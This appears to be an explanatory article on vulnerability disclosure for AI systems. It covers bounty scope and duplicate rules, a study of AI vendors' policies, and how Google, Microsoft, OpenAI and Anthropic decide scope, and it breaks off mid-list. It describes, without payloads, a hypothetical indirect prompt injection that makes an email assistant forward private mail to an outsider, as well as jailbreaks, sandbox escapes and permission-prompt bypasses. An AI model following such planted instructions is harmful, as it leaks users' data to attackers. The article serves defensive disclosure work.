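# Duplicate findings and scope rules in vulnerability disclosure for AI systems

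## How does a bug bounty or disclosure programme handle a report about an AI system?

A bug bounty programme is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who find flaws in its products and report them under published rules. A vulnerability disclosure policy also sets rules for reporting flaws, whether or not it offers payment. Both were first developed for ordinary software. Google has run a bounty programme for its websites since November 2010 but added generative AI products only in October 2023. It received more than 140 AI reports in the first year, according to its 2024 post *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one in six led a product team to change something, much the same rate as in the rest of the programme.

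Google and Microsoft handle reports themselves. Many other companies use a platform such as HackerOne, Bugcrowd or Intigriti, which hosts the programme, can supply staff to read reports first, and scores each researcher's results. Either way, somebody must decide whether a report is within the programme's scope (the products and kinds of flaw it accepts) and whether it repeats something already on record. Both decisions are harder than they look for AI systems.

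### One assistant, three attacks

A hypothetical email assistant runs on a large language model and can read a user's inbox, answer questions about it and send messages. A researcher sends her own test account an email containing text that a human reader would not notice. She then asks the assistant on that account to summarise the morning's mail. The assistant follows instructions in the hidden text and forwards the contents of other messages to an outside address.

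This is *indirect prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in content such as an email or web page, and an AI system reads and follows them against its user's interest. In real use, the victim would be the mailbox's owner, who had only asked for a summary.

In *direct prompt injection*, a user types input that makes the assistant depart from its developer's instructions in that user's own session. For example, the assistant might reveal the hidden setup text the company wrote for it or discuss subjects the company told it to avoid. Any harm is usually to the company. Other users are harmed only if the assistant can also access their data.

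A *jailbreak* makes the model produce harmful content that its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, the user of the email assistant might get it to write instructions for a weapon. This doesn't harm other customers, but it could harm people outside the product if somebody acts on what the model wrote. Jailbreaks overlap with prompt injection, since most of them also arrive as text that a user types. However, prompt injection overrides the developer's instructions for the product, while a jailbreak gets past the model's limits on harmful content.

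Programmes often sort attacks by something other than whether they are direct or indirect. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as they stood in March 2025, use neither word and base scope on whether there is a victim. An injection that the victim cannot see and that changes their account is in scope, while a jailbreak in one's own session is out of scope. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for companies, separates AI security (leaked system prompts, manipulated knowledge sources) from AI safety (harmful or biased output, evaded safeguards).

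Before she tests anything, the researcher needs to know that the company won't sue her. A *safe harbour* is an organisation's declaration that it authorises good-faith research and will take no legal action over it. HackerOne defines good faith as testing solely to find or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve security or safety. GitHub undertakes not to pursue civil or criminal action over accidental or good-faith breaches of its bounty policy. The US Justice Department dropped criminal charges for good-faith security research in 2022, as CyberScoop recounts, but people who study AI behaviour had less to rely on. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection. HackerOne (2026) published a safe harbour for AI research in January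 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to refrain from legal action, to exempt researchers from some terms of service, and to support them if a third party brings a claim. It covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so if the email assistant runs on another company's model, that model may not be covered.

### From submission to payment

The researcher submits a report describing what she did and what the assistant did, and the report is marked "new". The first review, called triage, checks whether the report is valid, in scope, not already reported and serious. On a platform, an outside analyst often reviews the report before the company's own team does. GitLab's *HackerOne Process* tells engineers to "trust but verify" the platform's work, then to decide whether the report is out of scope, a feature, informative or a duplicate before scoring its severity. At Microsoft,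 case managers and engineers reproduce and assess the report, typically in two weeks, and a separate bounty team then decides on any payment.

To decide whether the report is in scope, the analyst compares it with the programme's list, and the result depends heavily on the list's wording. HackerOne's guide offers companies a sample scope sentence saying that an AI assistant should not access other users' data or make account changes for the current user. Read literally, that sentence doesn't cover the invented report, in which the assistant read only its own user's mail and changed no setting. Google's March 2025 table is also an awkward fit, because its main entry for prompt injection concerns changes to the victim's account, and a leak doesn't change the account. A catch-all row for other clear security issues would probably have covered the report. Google's AI programme of October 2025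 removed the doubt by naming theft of sensitive data as a qualifying flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. SecurityWeek gives the top reward for that flaw as $15,000.

**Validity.** Next the analyst tries to reproduce the assistant's misbehaviour. If that fails, the analyst can mark the report "needs more info". HackerOne automatically closes reports that stay in that state for more than 30 days, without lowering the researcher's reputation. Google judges the impact a researcher has demonstrated, so she should show that mail left the account, not just argue that it could.

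The programme checks whether anyone has already reported the flaw. The usual test, which Anderson's *Duplicate, related or known vulnerability reports* gives to Intigriti's customers, is whether the fix for the first report would also have fixed the other. Applying the test requires reading the reports, because researchers describe the same flaw in very different words, some in a single sentence and others at great length, as HackerOne's *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal* points out. If a company on Bugcrowd says it already knew about a flaw, Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* requires it to name the earlier submission or, if the flaw is in the company's own tracker, to supply a record for comparison.

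**Severity.** GitLab uses CVSS, a standard formula for scoring software flaws. Google's abuse rules weigh impact against probability, which includes the chance that the victim notices. HackerOne's guide has an example bounty table for AI products, but two honest analysts using it could value the invented report thousands of dollars apart. The report could earn $7,000 as a "high-impact prompt injection", $1,500 as disclosure of another user's data, or $500 as disclosure of data "only about the current user". The $500 category fits poorly, since a stranger receives the mail.

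### What the closing statuses mean

Every report ends with a label that affects the researcher's standing and pay. The definitions below come from HackerOne's *Report States*, Intigriti's *Submission states & close reasons* and the help pages for Google's issue tracker, which is not specific to bounties.

| Status | Meaning | Effect on the researcher's record |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved (HackerOne) | The company has fixed the flaw, and nobody should be able to reproduce it | +7 points |
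| Duplicate (HackerOne) | Somebody reported it earlier, the company knew already, or one fix settles several reports | +2, 0 or −5, depending on how the original closed |
| Informative (HackerOne) | The information is valid but requires no action; often covers known issues and accepted risk | None |
| Accepted risk (Intigriti) | The flaw is real, and the company chooses not to fix it for business reasons | Improves the validity ratio |
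| Out of scope (Intigriti) | The policy excludes this product or kind of flaw | Lowers the validity ratio |
| Not applicable (HackerOne) | The report contains no valid, reproducible issue and shows no security consequence | −5 points |
| Won't fix: infeasible (Google) | The necessary changes are not reasonably possible | No score |
| Won't fix: intended behaviour (Google) | The product did what its maker expects in those circumstances | No score |

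For the email assistant, "resolved" would mean that hidden text can no longer make the assistant send mail out of the account. "Informative" might mean that the company accepts the description but plans to do nothing. "Intended behaviour" would be a bolder claim, that the assistant is supposed to send mail when a message contains instructions to do so.

Companies use the same labels to mean different things, and "won't fix" varies the most. In Google's tracker it covers infeasible repairs, intended behaviour, obsolete issues and reports that nobody could reproduce. Salesforce's *Achieve Success with Your Vulnerability Report* reserves "will not fix" for reports that were mistaken, and has a separate label for products "working as documented". Bugcrowd once used "won't fix" for reports that were technically true but did not apply in context, had some mitigation, or described a risk the customer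 accepted. In *The Informational Revolution*, it renamed the status "informational" and promised to treat it clearly as a form of acceptance. Bugcrowd's page for customers does so, but *Understanding Substates*, written for researchers, still puts "informational" under rejected reports, even though it counts them as valid.

The way a programme closes a report can affect the researcher's reputation. Microsoft counts "won't fix" as an invalid report when it calculates a researcher's accuracy, so ten reports that include two marked "won't fix" and one marked "not a security vulnerability" score 70%. Intigriti credits the researcher when a company accepts a risk. A correct report that is left unfixed for the same reason can therefore improve a researcher's record on Intigriti but lower her accuracy score at Microsoft. Intigriti also warns companies not to close a report as informative as a "kind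 rejection" when it is out of scope or not applicable.

The label a company gives a report when closing it can also affect whether the report is published. Under the default setting in HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, a report's contents become public within 30 days of a disclosure request if neither side objects, but only if the company closed the report as resolved.

### Why the first reporter gets the money

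Google pays only the first person to alert it to a previously unknown flaw, a rule it calls "First in, best dressed". A researcher therefore gets nothing if another researcher or Google's own engineers found the flaw first. At Microsoft, the first eligible outside report still earns the bounty if staff know of the flaw but have not yet released a fix. Before 2019 such a report earned 10% of the award, because Microsoft reasoned that it had learned nothing new. It changed the policy because it valued knowing what outsiders could find (Microsoft, 2019).

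The argument for paying only once for a finding is that a bounty buys information, and a duplicate report mostly adds reading. Paying for every duplicate would also encourage researchers to pass findings around among friends. But the second researcher may have done the same work, with no way to see earlier reports. Her report also has some value, since two people finding a flaw independently suggests that an attacker could find it too. Microsoft's 2019 argument supports this view, although the company extended payment only to the first outside researcher.

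Someone who reports a flaw that has already been reported usually gets some credit but no money. HackerOne gives two points for a duplicate of a resolved report, and Intigriti counts a duplicate in the researcher's favour. Microsoft's recognition scheme gave full points to the first reporter, half to the second and none to anyone after that. The company announced that leaderboards based on bounties would replace the points tables from July 2026. Microsoft may, however, pay a "differential" for a duplicate that contains something it did not know. Under HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards*, companies should pay for the value they receive. When the same weakness appears in many similar places, they should reward the first three reports in full and give one discretionary bonus for the rest.

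### Where an AI flaw differs from a software bug

These procedures assume that a flaw can be reproduced reliably. With most software bugs, the same request to the same version fails in the same way each time, and an analyst can confirm it in an afternoon. But a language model's output varies between runs. Google's triage staff found that the response might not recur even with the same prompt, model, tuning and configuration, and that a clear report with a video was sometimes not enough to reproduce it. They couldn't tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the behaviour happened "about once every hundred times". Retraining can also make a flaw disappear and later come back. A researcher could therefore have an accurate report closed as "not applicable" and lose five points.

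Attackers can also reword their instructions without limit. Ordinary attacks have variants too. In an example from HackerOne's standards, a company receives a report of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in a visitor's browser, and blocks the reported input with a filter without repairing the code underneath. The researcher then finds another input that gets through. HackerOne advises the company to pay her again and fix the underlying vulnerability. The email assistant has no faulty line of code to correct, because the problem comes from the way the model treats any text it reads. Google suggested in 2024 that the number of possible jailbreaks might be infinite, and it gave the difficulty of telling them apart as one reason for leaving them out of its programme. For AI safety reports, HackerOne's guide partly avoids the problem by recommending a fixed payment for each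 kind of forbidden result, because many different methods can produce the same one.

A repair may lower an attack's success rate without removing the flaw. Suppose the hidden email works 40 times in 100 before the company retrains the model and twice in 100 afterwards. By HackerOne's definition, the report is not resolved, because a patient analyst could still reproduce the attack. The report's status also affects whether later reports earn rewards. Bugcrowd does not let a company mark a new report as a duplicate of a resolved one. If the flaw still works, the new report counts as unique and can earn a reward, so a company that declares the injection fixed may end up paying for each rewording that still succeeds. If the company instead admits that the weakness remains and leaves the original report open, the new report is a duplicate and typically earns nothing.

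The company can avoid this problem by fixing something other than the model. For example, if the assistant cannot send mail to a new address until the user approves it, an analyst can test that approval step like any other software, regardless of how the model responds to the hidden text.

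## What do AI companies' published policies accept and refuse?

Before reporting the hidden-email attack, the researcher would look for the company's rules for reporting flaws, but more than a third of AI companies publish neither rules nor an address to write to. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the published policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and recorded which AI flaws they accept. They retitled the paper *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a line from Google's bounty rules, for the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium.

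### How the researchers collected and coded the policies

Piao and colleagues used product lists from Gartner, a market-research firm, rather than companies' own claims, because many products advertised as AI contain very little of it. The lists covered nine categories, including model providers, code assistants and data science platforms. Gartner has a commercial reason to keep the lists complete because its customers use them when they buy software. The researchers counted each company once, under its most important product.

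They then searched for each company's policy in security.txt files (a standard way for a website to publish its security contact), on the platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, through search engines and on the company's own site. They found no policy for 96 companies and collected 168 policy documents from the others.

The researchers divided each document into up to 15 elements, such as products in scope, ineligible flaws and safe harbour. They found 48 companies that mentioned AI flaws and split those companies' text about AI into 422 units of one idea each. Two researchers separately labelled a random sample of 100 units and agreed strongly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (the measure discounts chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement). One researcher then labelled the remaining units alone, so most labels reflect one person's judgement, though two people had tested the codebook.

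### Who has a policy at all

About 40% of the 264 companies run a bounty programme, 16% accept reports without paying for them, and 8% offer only an email address or similar contact. The remaining 36% have no public channel, and most of these (27% of the whole sample) also publish no statement about their security.

Only 18% of the companies mention AI flaws in their policies. Companies that make models do so most often, at 48%. Only 8% of model makers lack a reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that outsiders may find those platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot, which would make the gap a little less worrying.

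Companies that mention AI in their policies also tend to write fuller ones. Two-thirds offer some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of companies whose policies don't mention AI, and 65% commit to a response time, compared with 31%. This probably reflects more experienced security teams, since nothing about AI requires a company to commit to a response time.

The researchers found public reward information for AI flaws in 33 programmes. Twenty use the same scale as for ordinary flaws. Nine pay more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of comparable severity, and four pay less. No programme pays more for an AI flaw than for its most serious ordinary flaws.

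### Proactive, silent and restrictive companies

Piao and colleagues sort all 264 companies into three profiles.

The 46 **proactive** companies tell researchers what to do with an AI flaw, and they fall into three groups. Nine "active supporters", including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Hugging Face, invite AI reports and explain what qualifies, often with examples or testing guides. Twenty-nine "integrationists", including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or flaws to their existing scope lists, usually with little explanation. Eight "back channel" companies exclude AI issues from the reward programme but provide an unpaid route, such as a web form or a dedicated email address. OpenAI was in this last group when the researchers collected their data, but it has since opened a public bounty for safety and abuse issues, which it announced in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

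**Silent (115 companies).** These companies accept vulnerability reports but don't mention AI in their policies. Sixty-six publish their own policies. The other 49 use a platform, and HackerOne and Bugcrowd let researchers select an AI category when submitting a report. A researcher can label a report "prompt injection" without knowing whether the company accepts such reports. A company in this group may still accept them. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, has no AI rules in its policy but has patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.

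Of the 103 companies classed as **restrictive**, 96 have no reporting channel for any kind of flaw, so the label is misleading for most of the group. The other seven explicitly refuse AI reports. For example, Tripadvisor rules out attacks on its AI systems, the Greek shopping site Skroutz excludes its chatbot, and the Brazilian bank Nubank excludes applications based on language models but describes the exclusion as temporary.

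Piao and colleagues count 48 companies that mention AI flaws, but the 46 proactive companies and the seven that exclude AI add up to 53. The discrepancy is too small to change the overall pattern, which is that few companies refuse reports of AI flaws outright and most don't say whether they accept them.

### Which flaws are in scope

The researchers found 140 places where a company put a particular kind of AI flaw in or out of scope. These are the counts for nine of the 18 kinds they recorded.

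| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Total mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Failure of authorisation (someone does what they have no permission to do) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers) | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 | 9 |
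| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) | 1 | 6 | 7 |

Percentages based on these counts look more precise than they are. If one more company that mentions hallucination decided to accept it, the acceptance rate would rise from 14% to 29%. The paper also reports inconsistent acceptance rates in different passages, with 45% and 42% for harmful output and 17% and 14% for hallucination. The counts support 45% for harmful output and 14% for hallucination.

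Some categories are methods of attack and others are results, so one attack can belong to two rows. The hidden text in the email is a prompt injection, which companies accept in 10 of 14 mentions. It also gives a stranger access to the user's mail, and companies accept unauthorised data access in all nine mentions. The researcher might therefore do better to begin her report with the stolen messages than the hidden text.

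A simple division into "in" and "out" also leaves out conditions. According to Piao and colleagues, Asana, which makes project-management software, lists prompt injection among its eligible flaws. But Asana considers these reports only if the attack has a measurable effect on its own security, "not just manipulating the AI model", so it presumably turns down many of the prompt injections that people send it. The row for harmful or insecure output covers offensive text, but it may also cover output that another program handles unsafely, which is much closer to an ordinary software bug. Some of the ten acceptances may be for that second kind of problem, so the figure is weak evidence that companies want reports of offensive text.

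### Why companies refuse

The most common reason for refusing a report, given by eight companies, is that it doesn't demonstrate any impact. Seven say the supposed attack is expected behaviour. The travel site Skyscanner, for example, treats some issues as acceptable behaviour from a language model. Five companies refuse reports of behaviour that nobody can reproduce consistently. Four accept the risk because it is low, and GitHub describes this as a trade-off between security and usability. Two, including OpenAI, say they cannot patch the problem. OpenAI argued that model safety issues were not separate flaws it could fix directly.

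A researcher can answer some of these objections with a stronger demonstration, such as when a company doubts the impact or cannot reproduce the behaviour. Several active supporters provide for this in their rules. Priceline reviews AI reports case by case and pays for flaws that someone can exploit in a meaningful way. But a stronger demonstration won't help if the company considers the behaviour normal, because it only shows the company what it already believes. It also won't help if the company has accepted the risk or thinks a repair is impossible, unless the researcher can show that the harm is greater than the company assumed.

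Few companies refuse reports on the grounds that the flaw can't be fixed, although that is the argument most specific to AI. They more often object that a report shows no impact or can't be reproduced, which are also common objections to reports of ordinary software bugs.

This evidence comes only from public documents. Ten companies in the sample run private bounty programmes, whose rules only invited researchers can read, so Piao and colleagues could not see those rules. They did not study what companies decided about actual reports. A company might pay for a flaw that it has never listed, or reject one that appears to meet its rules. The sample also leans towards large, well-known vendors. The study's preliminary look at smaller companies that use off-the-shelf AI suggested that they had not yet adopted explicit AI rules, so 18% may be too high for the industry as a whole.

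### How the rules have changed since 2018

The researchers compared archived copies of the policies and read the change logs on bounty platforms. They found 205 AI-related changes at 46 companies between 2018 and August 2025. The earliest was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty program.

The next change they list is Asana's note on prompt injection, dated June 2020 in one passage and March 2020 in another. Both dates are probably wrong, since *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) places the first identification of prompt injection in 2022. Perhaps the date belongs to a version of Asana's page from before the company added the note.

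Only three companies made AI-related changes to their policies in 2021 and 2022. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and seven companies updated their policies in 2023. At least 20 did so in 2024, and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025, including seven that addressed AI flaws for the first time. Companies typically first named the products researchers could test, then added rewards and definitions of particular flaws. Overall, 38% of the changes brought something into scope and 19% ruled something out. In 2023, for instance, four companies excluded issues such as off-topic chatbot replies.

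Companies were slow to name some well-known attacks in their policies. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but Google and Microsoft were the first companies to put such attacks explicitly in scope, in 2023. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection and jailbreaks. These delays were partly in updating the written policies, since a company could have accepted an AI flaw under its general rules, or dealt with it internally, before naming it in a policy.

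Later figures show more activity but don't update the study's count. In a press release about its 2025 report, HackerOne said 1,121 customer programmes had AI in scope, up 270% in a year. However, HackerOne's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* describes the same 1,121 as programmes that either had AI in scope or had received a valid AI report, so some of those companies may have written nothing about AI.

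HackerOne (2026) also says that valid AI reports rose 222% in two years and that those about misinformation rose 455%. Any growth in misinformation reports is a little surprising, given how few companies in the Edinburgh study accept reports of hallucination. Without the underlying counts, though, the increase could be from a handful of reports to a few dozen.

Companies have continued to change their rules. The researchers classed Adobe as an integrationist, which by their definition has no separate pricing for AI. But an undated Adobe post describes a separate reward tier of up to $15,000 for AI flaws, so Adobe may now belong with the active supporters.

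### Do AI flaws need their own rules?

One side argues that existing rules are enough if people describe a flaw by the security property it breaks. Grotto and Dempsey (2021), in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, argued early on for applying established disclosure policies to machine learning. Piao and colleagues give the example of a flaw that leaks customers' data. They argue that the company should pay to fix it whether the attacker used prompt injection or SQL injection, a much older attack on databases.

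Their counts give this position some support. When the description of a flaw concerned a security goal of the whole system, such as protecting data or checking permissions, companies put the flaw in scope in 29 of 32 mentions. They accepted jailbreaks and hallucinations much less often. People who hold this view can reply that jailbreaks and hallucinations are often not security flaws, and that the change is in how much harm the public expects a company to prevent. For example, people don't expect the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the grammar in an abusive letter.

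Piao and colleagues go further and suggest that most companies appear to agree, since 82% have no AI-specific policy. That inference is weak because the 82% includes the companies with no reporting channel of any kind, and a company that has never written a disclosure policy hasn't taken a position on what should be in one.

One reason for separate rules is that everybody expects a model to make some mistakes, as *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out. A report that a spam filter missed one email is almost useless to the company, but the company needs to know if somebody finds an easy way to get any email past the filter. For cases in between, someone must decide how many errors amount to a flaw. Ordinary disclosure rules offer little help because they assume a clearer difference between a system that an attacker has exploited and one that is working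 normally. Fixing a flaw may even involve changing what the company offers the model for.

Cattell and colleagues propose defining a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits. Developers would publish those limits in an expanded model card, a document that describes what a model is for. An independent panel would settle disputes. A company could describe its product so narrowly that hardly anything counted as a flaw, but the proposal partly deals with this by also covering common uses the developer had not foreseen.

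Both sides would accept the hidden-email report, because private mail left the account. They disagree about a chatbot that gives false medical information or treats one group of users worse than another without anyone breaking in. Piao and colleagues examined 320 incidents involving companies in their study, taken from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accept reports about content safety. The comparison probably overstates the gap, since the database depends heavily on news coverage and a false statement by a famous chatbot makes an easier story than a quiet data leak. Even so, many complaints fall outside the existing rules. The researchers recommend that companies at least track these problems through a separate safety channel, but don't ask them to include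 the problems in their bounty programmes.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems and consulted 49 experts, suggests moving the scope decision to a later stage. The forms it examined from Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd, covered only vulnerabilities in the company's own systems, while several public databases accepted almost any kind of problem in anyone's system. Researchers often could not tell where a report belonged, even after reading the documentation.

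Longpre and colleagues built a shared reporting form, also called FLARE-AI, that accepts every kind of flaw. The person reporting first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine the later questions and which organisations the form suggests. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the form directs the person to the appropriate authorities instead of taking the report.

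Reports submitted through this form can also enter an older system for handling software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts at the university's CERT Coordination Center, which has long handled vulnerabilities that affect several companies, will review the reports and contact developers when they think it is warranted. Researchers using the form no longer have to work out whether a finding is a security flaw before reporting it. But developers still apply their own rules, and a developer whose rules exclude jailbreaks can close a jailbreak report regardless of how it arrived.

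## What tests do the largest AI developers apply to decide scope?

Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all run public bounties for flaws in their AI products, and all four exclude jailbreaks. Google sorts reports by what the attack does, Microsoft by severity, and Anthropic by whether the fault is in its code or its model, while OpenAI divides reports between two programmes. Despite these differences, scope in most cases depends on much the same questions: whether the attack harms anyone besides the attacker, whether it changes an account or leaks data, whether it gets past a limit the company promised to enforce, and whether the company could fix the flaw.

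The rules are recent. Google announced its AI Vulnerability Reward Program on 6 October 2025, and OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty to its existing security bounty on 25 March 2026. Anthropic's bug bounty policy dates from 7 May 2026, the day it closed an older disclosure programme to new reports and sent researchers to the bounty. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* launched in October 2023, and its revision history lists 15 changes from then to April 2026. The Copilot rules depend on a separate severity classification for AI systems, which had its present wording by June 2026. Because the rules change this often, it matters which version applies. Anthropic promises to judge a flaw under the policy in force when the researcher disclosed it.

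### A victim other than the attacker

Microsoft excludes prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone but the attacker. A user who gets Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to ignore its instructions in her own chat will therefore usually earn nothing for reporting it. She may have a valid report if she hides instructions in a web page and someone else's Copilot follows them.

Google seems to draw the same line, although press accounts of its programme differ. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (behaviour a model's developers did not intend) as out of scope. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists prompt injection as covered. Both can be right if Google excludes direct prompt injection and judges indirect prompt injection by its effect on the victim. That reading fits the rest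 of the programme, which pays for attacks that change a victim's data or leak sensitive information, because hidden instructions are an obvious way to do either.

OpenAI's safety bounty covers "third party prompt injection", also called indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent (an AI product that takes actions for its user, such as browsing websites). To be in scope, the attack must make the agent do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information.

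A flaw can also be in scope if it harms the company without directly harming customers. Google pays for reports of ways to steal a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. OpenAI accepts reports of model output that reveals proprietary information about how its models reason, and of ways to evade a suspension or ban.

All four companies exclude jailbreaks, and their stated reasons have more to do with how they would fix a jailbreak than with whether it has a victim. A victim requirement doesn't explain the exclusion, since jailbreaks can also harm people other than the attacker.

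### A changed account or leaked data

Google divides attacks into eight categories, labelled S1, S2 and A1 to A6. The most serious, S1, covers attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact", as quoted by TechRadar. Other attacks in scope include leaking sensitive information without the user's approval, using server features without authorisation, and persistently manipulating a victim's AI environment. The last presumably includes planting a false instruction in an assistant's memory, where it could affect every later conversation.

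Google accepts denial of service only if it is persistent. It accepts phishing if an attacker can insert lasting page code that other users will see on a Google-branded site, the site doesn't warn them that the content came from a user, and the result is convincing. A fake login box that an AI product shows one user once, in her own session, wouldn't qualify.

The reward depends on the product as well as the attack. Google has three tiers:

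- **Flagship** covers AI features in Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications. The top reward is $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data, and $15,000 for leaking sensitive data.
- **Standard** covers AI features in AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and the other Workspace applications. The top reward is $15,000 for either kind of attack.
- **Other** covers most remaining AI features in Google products, where a leak of sensitive data earns at most $10,000.

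Bonuses for a good report and a novel finding can raise the maximum to $30,000.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, these rules apply only to AI-related issues, which Google defines as flaws in which interaction with a generative AI system is integral. An ordinary bug on a page with a chatbot would therefore fall under other rules. Google's staff admitted that the scope of AI rewards had not always been clear. To reduce what researchers lose by guessing the wrong category, one panel now reviews every reward and pays the highest amount available under either the abuse table or the security table.

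The emphasis on accounts and data goes back to Google's first AI criteria. In October 2023, Google (2023) accepted reports of tampering with a model's training data only if the model's output then changed a victim's account or data. Reports of tampering that only made the model give odd answers were ineligible, even if the answers reached many people.

Microsoft makes a similar judgement through its severity ratings for flaws in AI systems. It bases these ratings, which include Critical, Important, Moderate and Low, on the consequences of the attack and the sensitivity of the information involved.

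| Flaw | Rating |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection that takes another user's data or performs privileged actions for that user, with no action by the victim | Critical |
| The same attack, but the victim must click something | Important |
| Copying a model | Critical if the model is confidential, Low if it is public |
| Extracting another user's inputs | Important if they are confidential, otherwise Low |
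| Reconstructing records from the training data | Important if they are confidential, Moderate if general, Low if public |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | Moderate if it is confidential, otherwise Low |
| Extracting a service's system prompt | Not a vulnerability |

The ratings for leaks use data classes from Microsoft's separate classification for online services. For a leak to count as a flaw, an attacker must also be able to extract the information with enough confidence or accuracy. A guess that a hospital's records were in the training data doesn't count, even if it happens to be right.

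Microsoft uses severity to decide both which flaws to fix first and which to pay for, but the thresholds differ. In the May 2024 version of its online services classification, it said it always gives priority to fixing Important and Critical issues, which means Moderate ones can wait. Low-severity flaws earn nothing, but *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI Bounty Program* (2025) announced rewards of up to $5,000 for Moderate flaws in the consumer versions of Copilot, on the grounds that these could also have significant security implications.

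The policy on Moderate flaws also varies between Microsoft's own products. For a hacking event in February and March 2026, Microsoft ran a bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, that paid only for Critical and Important flaws. Only event participants could claim the rewards.

Awards in Microsoft's Copilot bounty depend on the type of vulnerability as well as its severity. For vulnerabilities rated Critical, the best reports earn $30,000 for code injection, $12,000 for "information disclosure", and $8,000 for "inference manipulation", the class that contains prompt injection. When a report qualifies for several awards, Microsoft pays the highest one. A researcher whose prompt injection steals files could therefore earn up to $4,000 more by showing that the finding also qualifies as information disclosure.

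### A limit the company promised to enforce

Some AI products are supposed to run code or change files, so doing either is not in itself a vulnerability. The company has to decide whether the attack crossed a *security boundary*, a limit the company promises to enforce, such as a sandbox or a required user approval.

OpenAI's code interpreter runs Python code in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from the rest of the system. In its security bounty rules as of November 2025, OpenAI describes this as an intended feature and rejects reports that someone ran code there. A researcher who thinks she has escaped the sandbox must include the output of a command that identifies the operating system, and OpenAI provides an example of the output from inside the sandbox for comparison. The warning appears under a heading in capitals that tells readers to stop and not skim, which suggests that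 OpenAI has had to close many reports of code run inside the sandbox.

OpenAI and Microsoft also exclude cases in which a model only appears to run code. A chatbot can produce a convincing list of files from a server that doesn't exist, and a researcher who hasn't checked may mistake the list for evidence of a break-in.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on a user's own computer. By default it asks permission to run them, and Anthropic treats a way of bypassing this prompt as a vulnerability. Anthropic is working on a broader fix, so it warns that new reports of this kind are likely to be duplicates. A user can also turn on a mode that automatically accepts edits to any file in the current folder, and other software on the computer may then execute one of those files. Anthropic says this is the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on, not a vulnerability in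 Claude Code.

An attacker's code could end up running on the user's computer in either case. Anthropic distinguishes the two cases by what the user agreed to, which is useful because an analyst can check it. But a user who agrees to automatic edits may not realise that editing a file can lead to running it. Microsoft's rules for the 2026 hacking event put a comparable burden on customers by excluding flaws in agents that users had built with an insecure design.

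Anthropic's broader rule separates faults in its systems from faults in its models. The bounty covers vulnerabilities in "infrastructure and code" and excludes issues with model content and responses, including jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, makes the same distinction. Its examples of technical flaws are common web problems, such as SQL injection and misconfiguration, and it excludes adversarial testing of models.

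Anthropic does want to hear about model safety, but it has several places to send a report:

- The bounty policy gives one email address for jailbreaks and other safety issues. The disclosure policy and Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* give a different one.
- Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form for universal jailbreaks that draw out information related to biological threats.
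- Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* rewards researchers, who must apply to join, for jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters for harmful requests and answers.

The model safety bounty page refers technical vulnerabilities back to the disclosure policy. This works well enough for a jailbreak or a misconfigured server, but less well for an attack that uses the model's behaviour to steal data, because such an attack resembles both.

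### A fix the company could make

OpenAI has relied most openly on whether it can fix a problem. From 2023, its security bounty excluded model safety issues because, OpenAI explained, fixing them often takes substantial research and a broader approach. It asked people to report them through a model behaviour form instead, so its researchers could use the reports to improve the model. An issue with a model's response could still qualify for the bounty if it had a further security impact that OpenAI could directly verify on an in-scope service.

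The Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026 accepts abuse and safety risks that don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. OpenAI lists three kinds:

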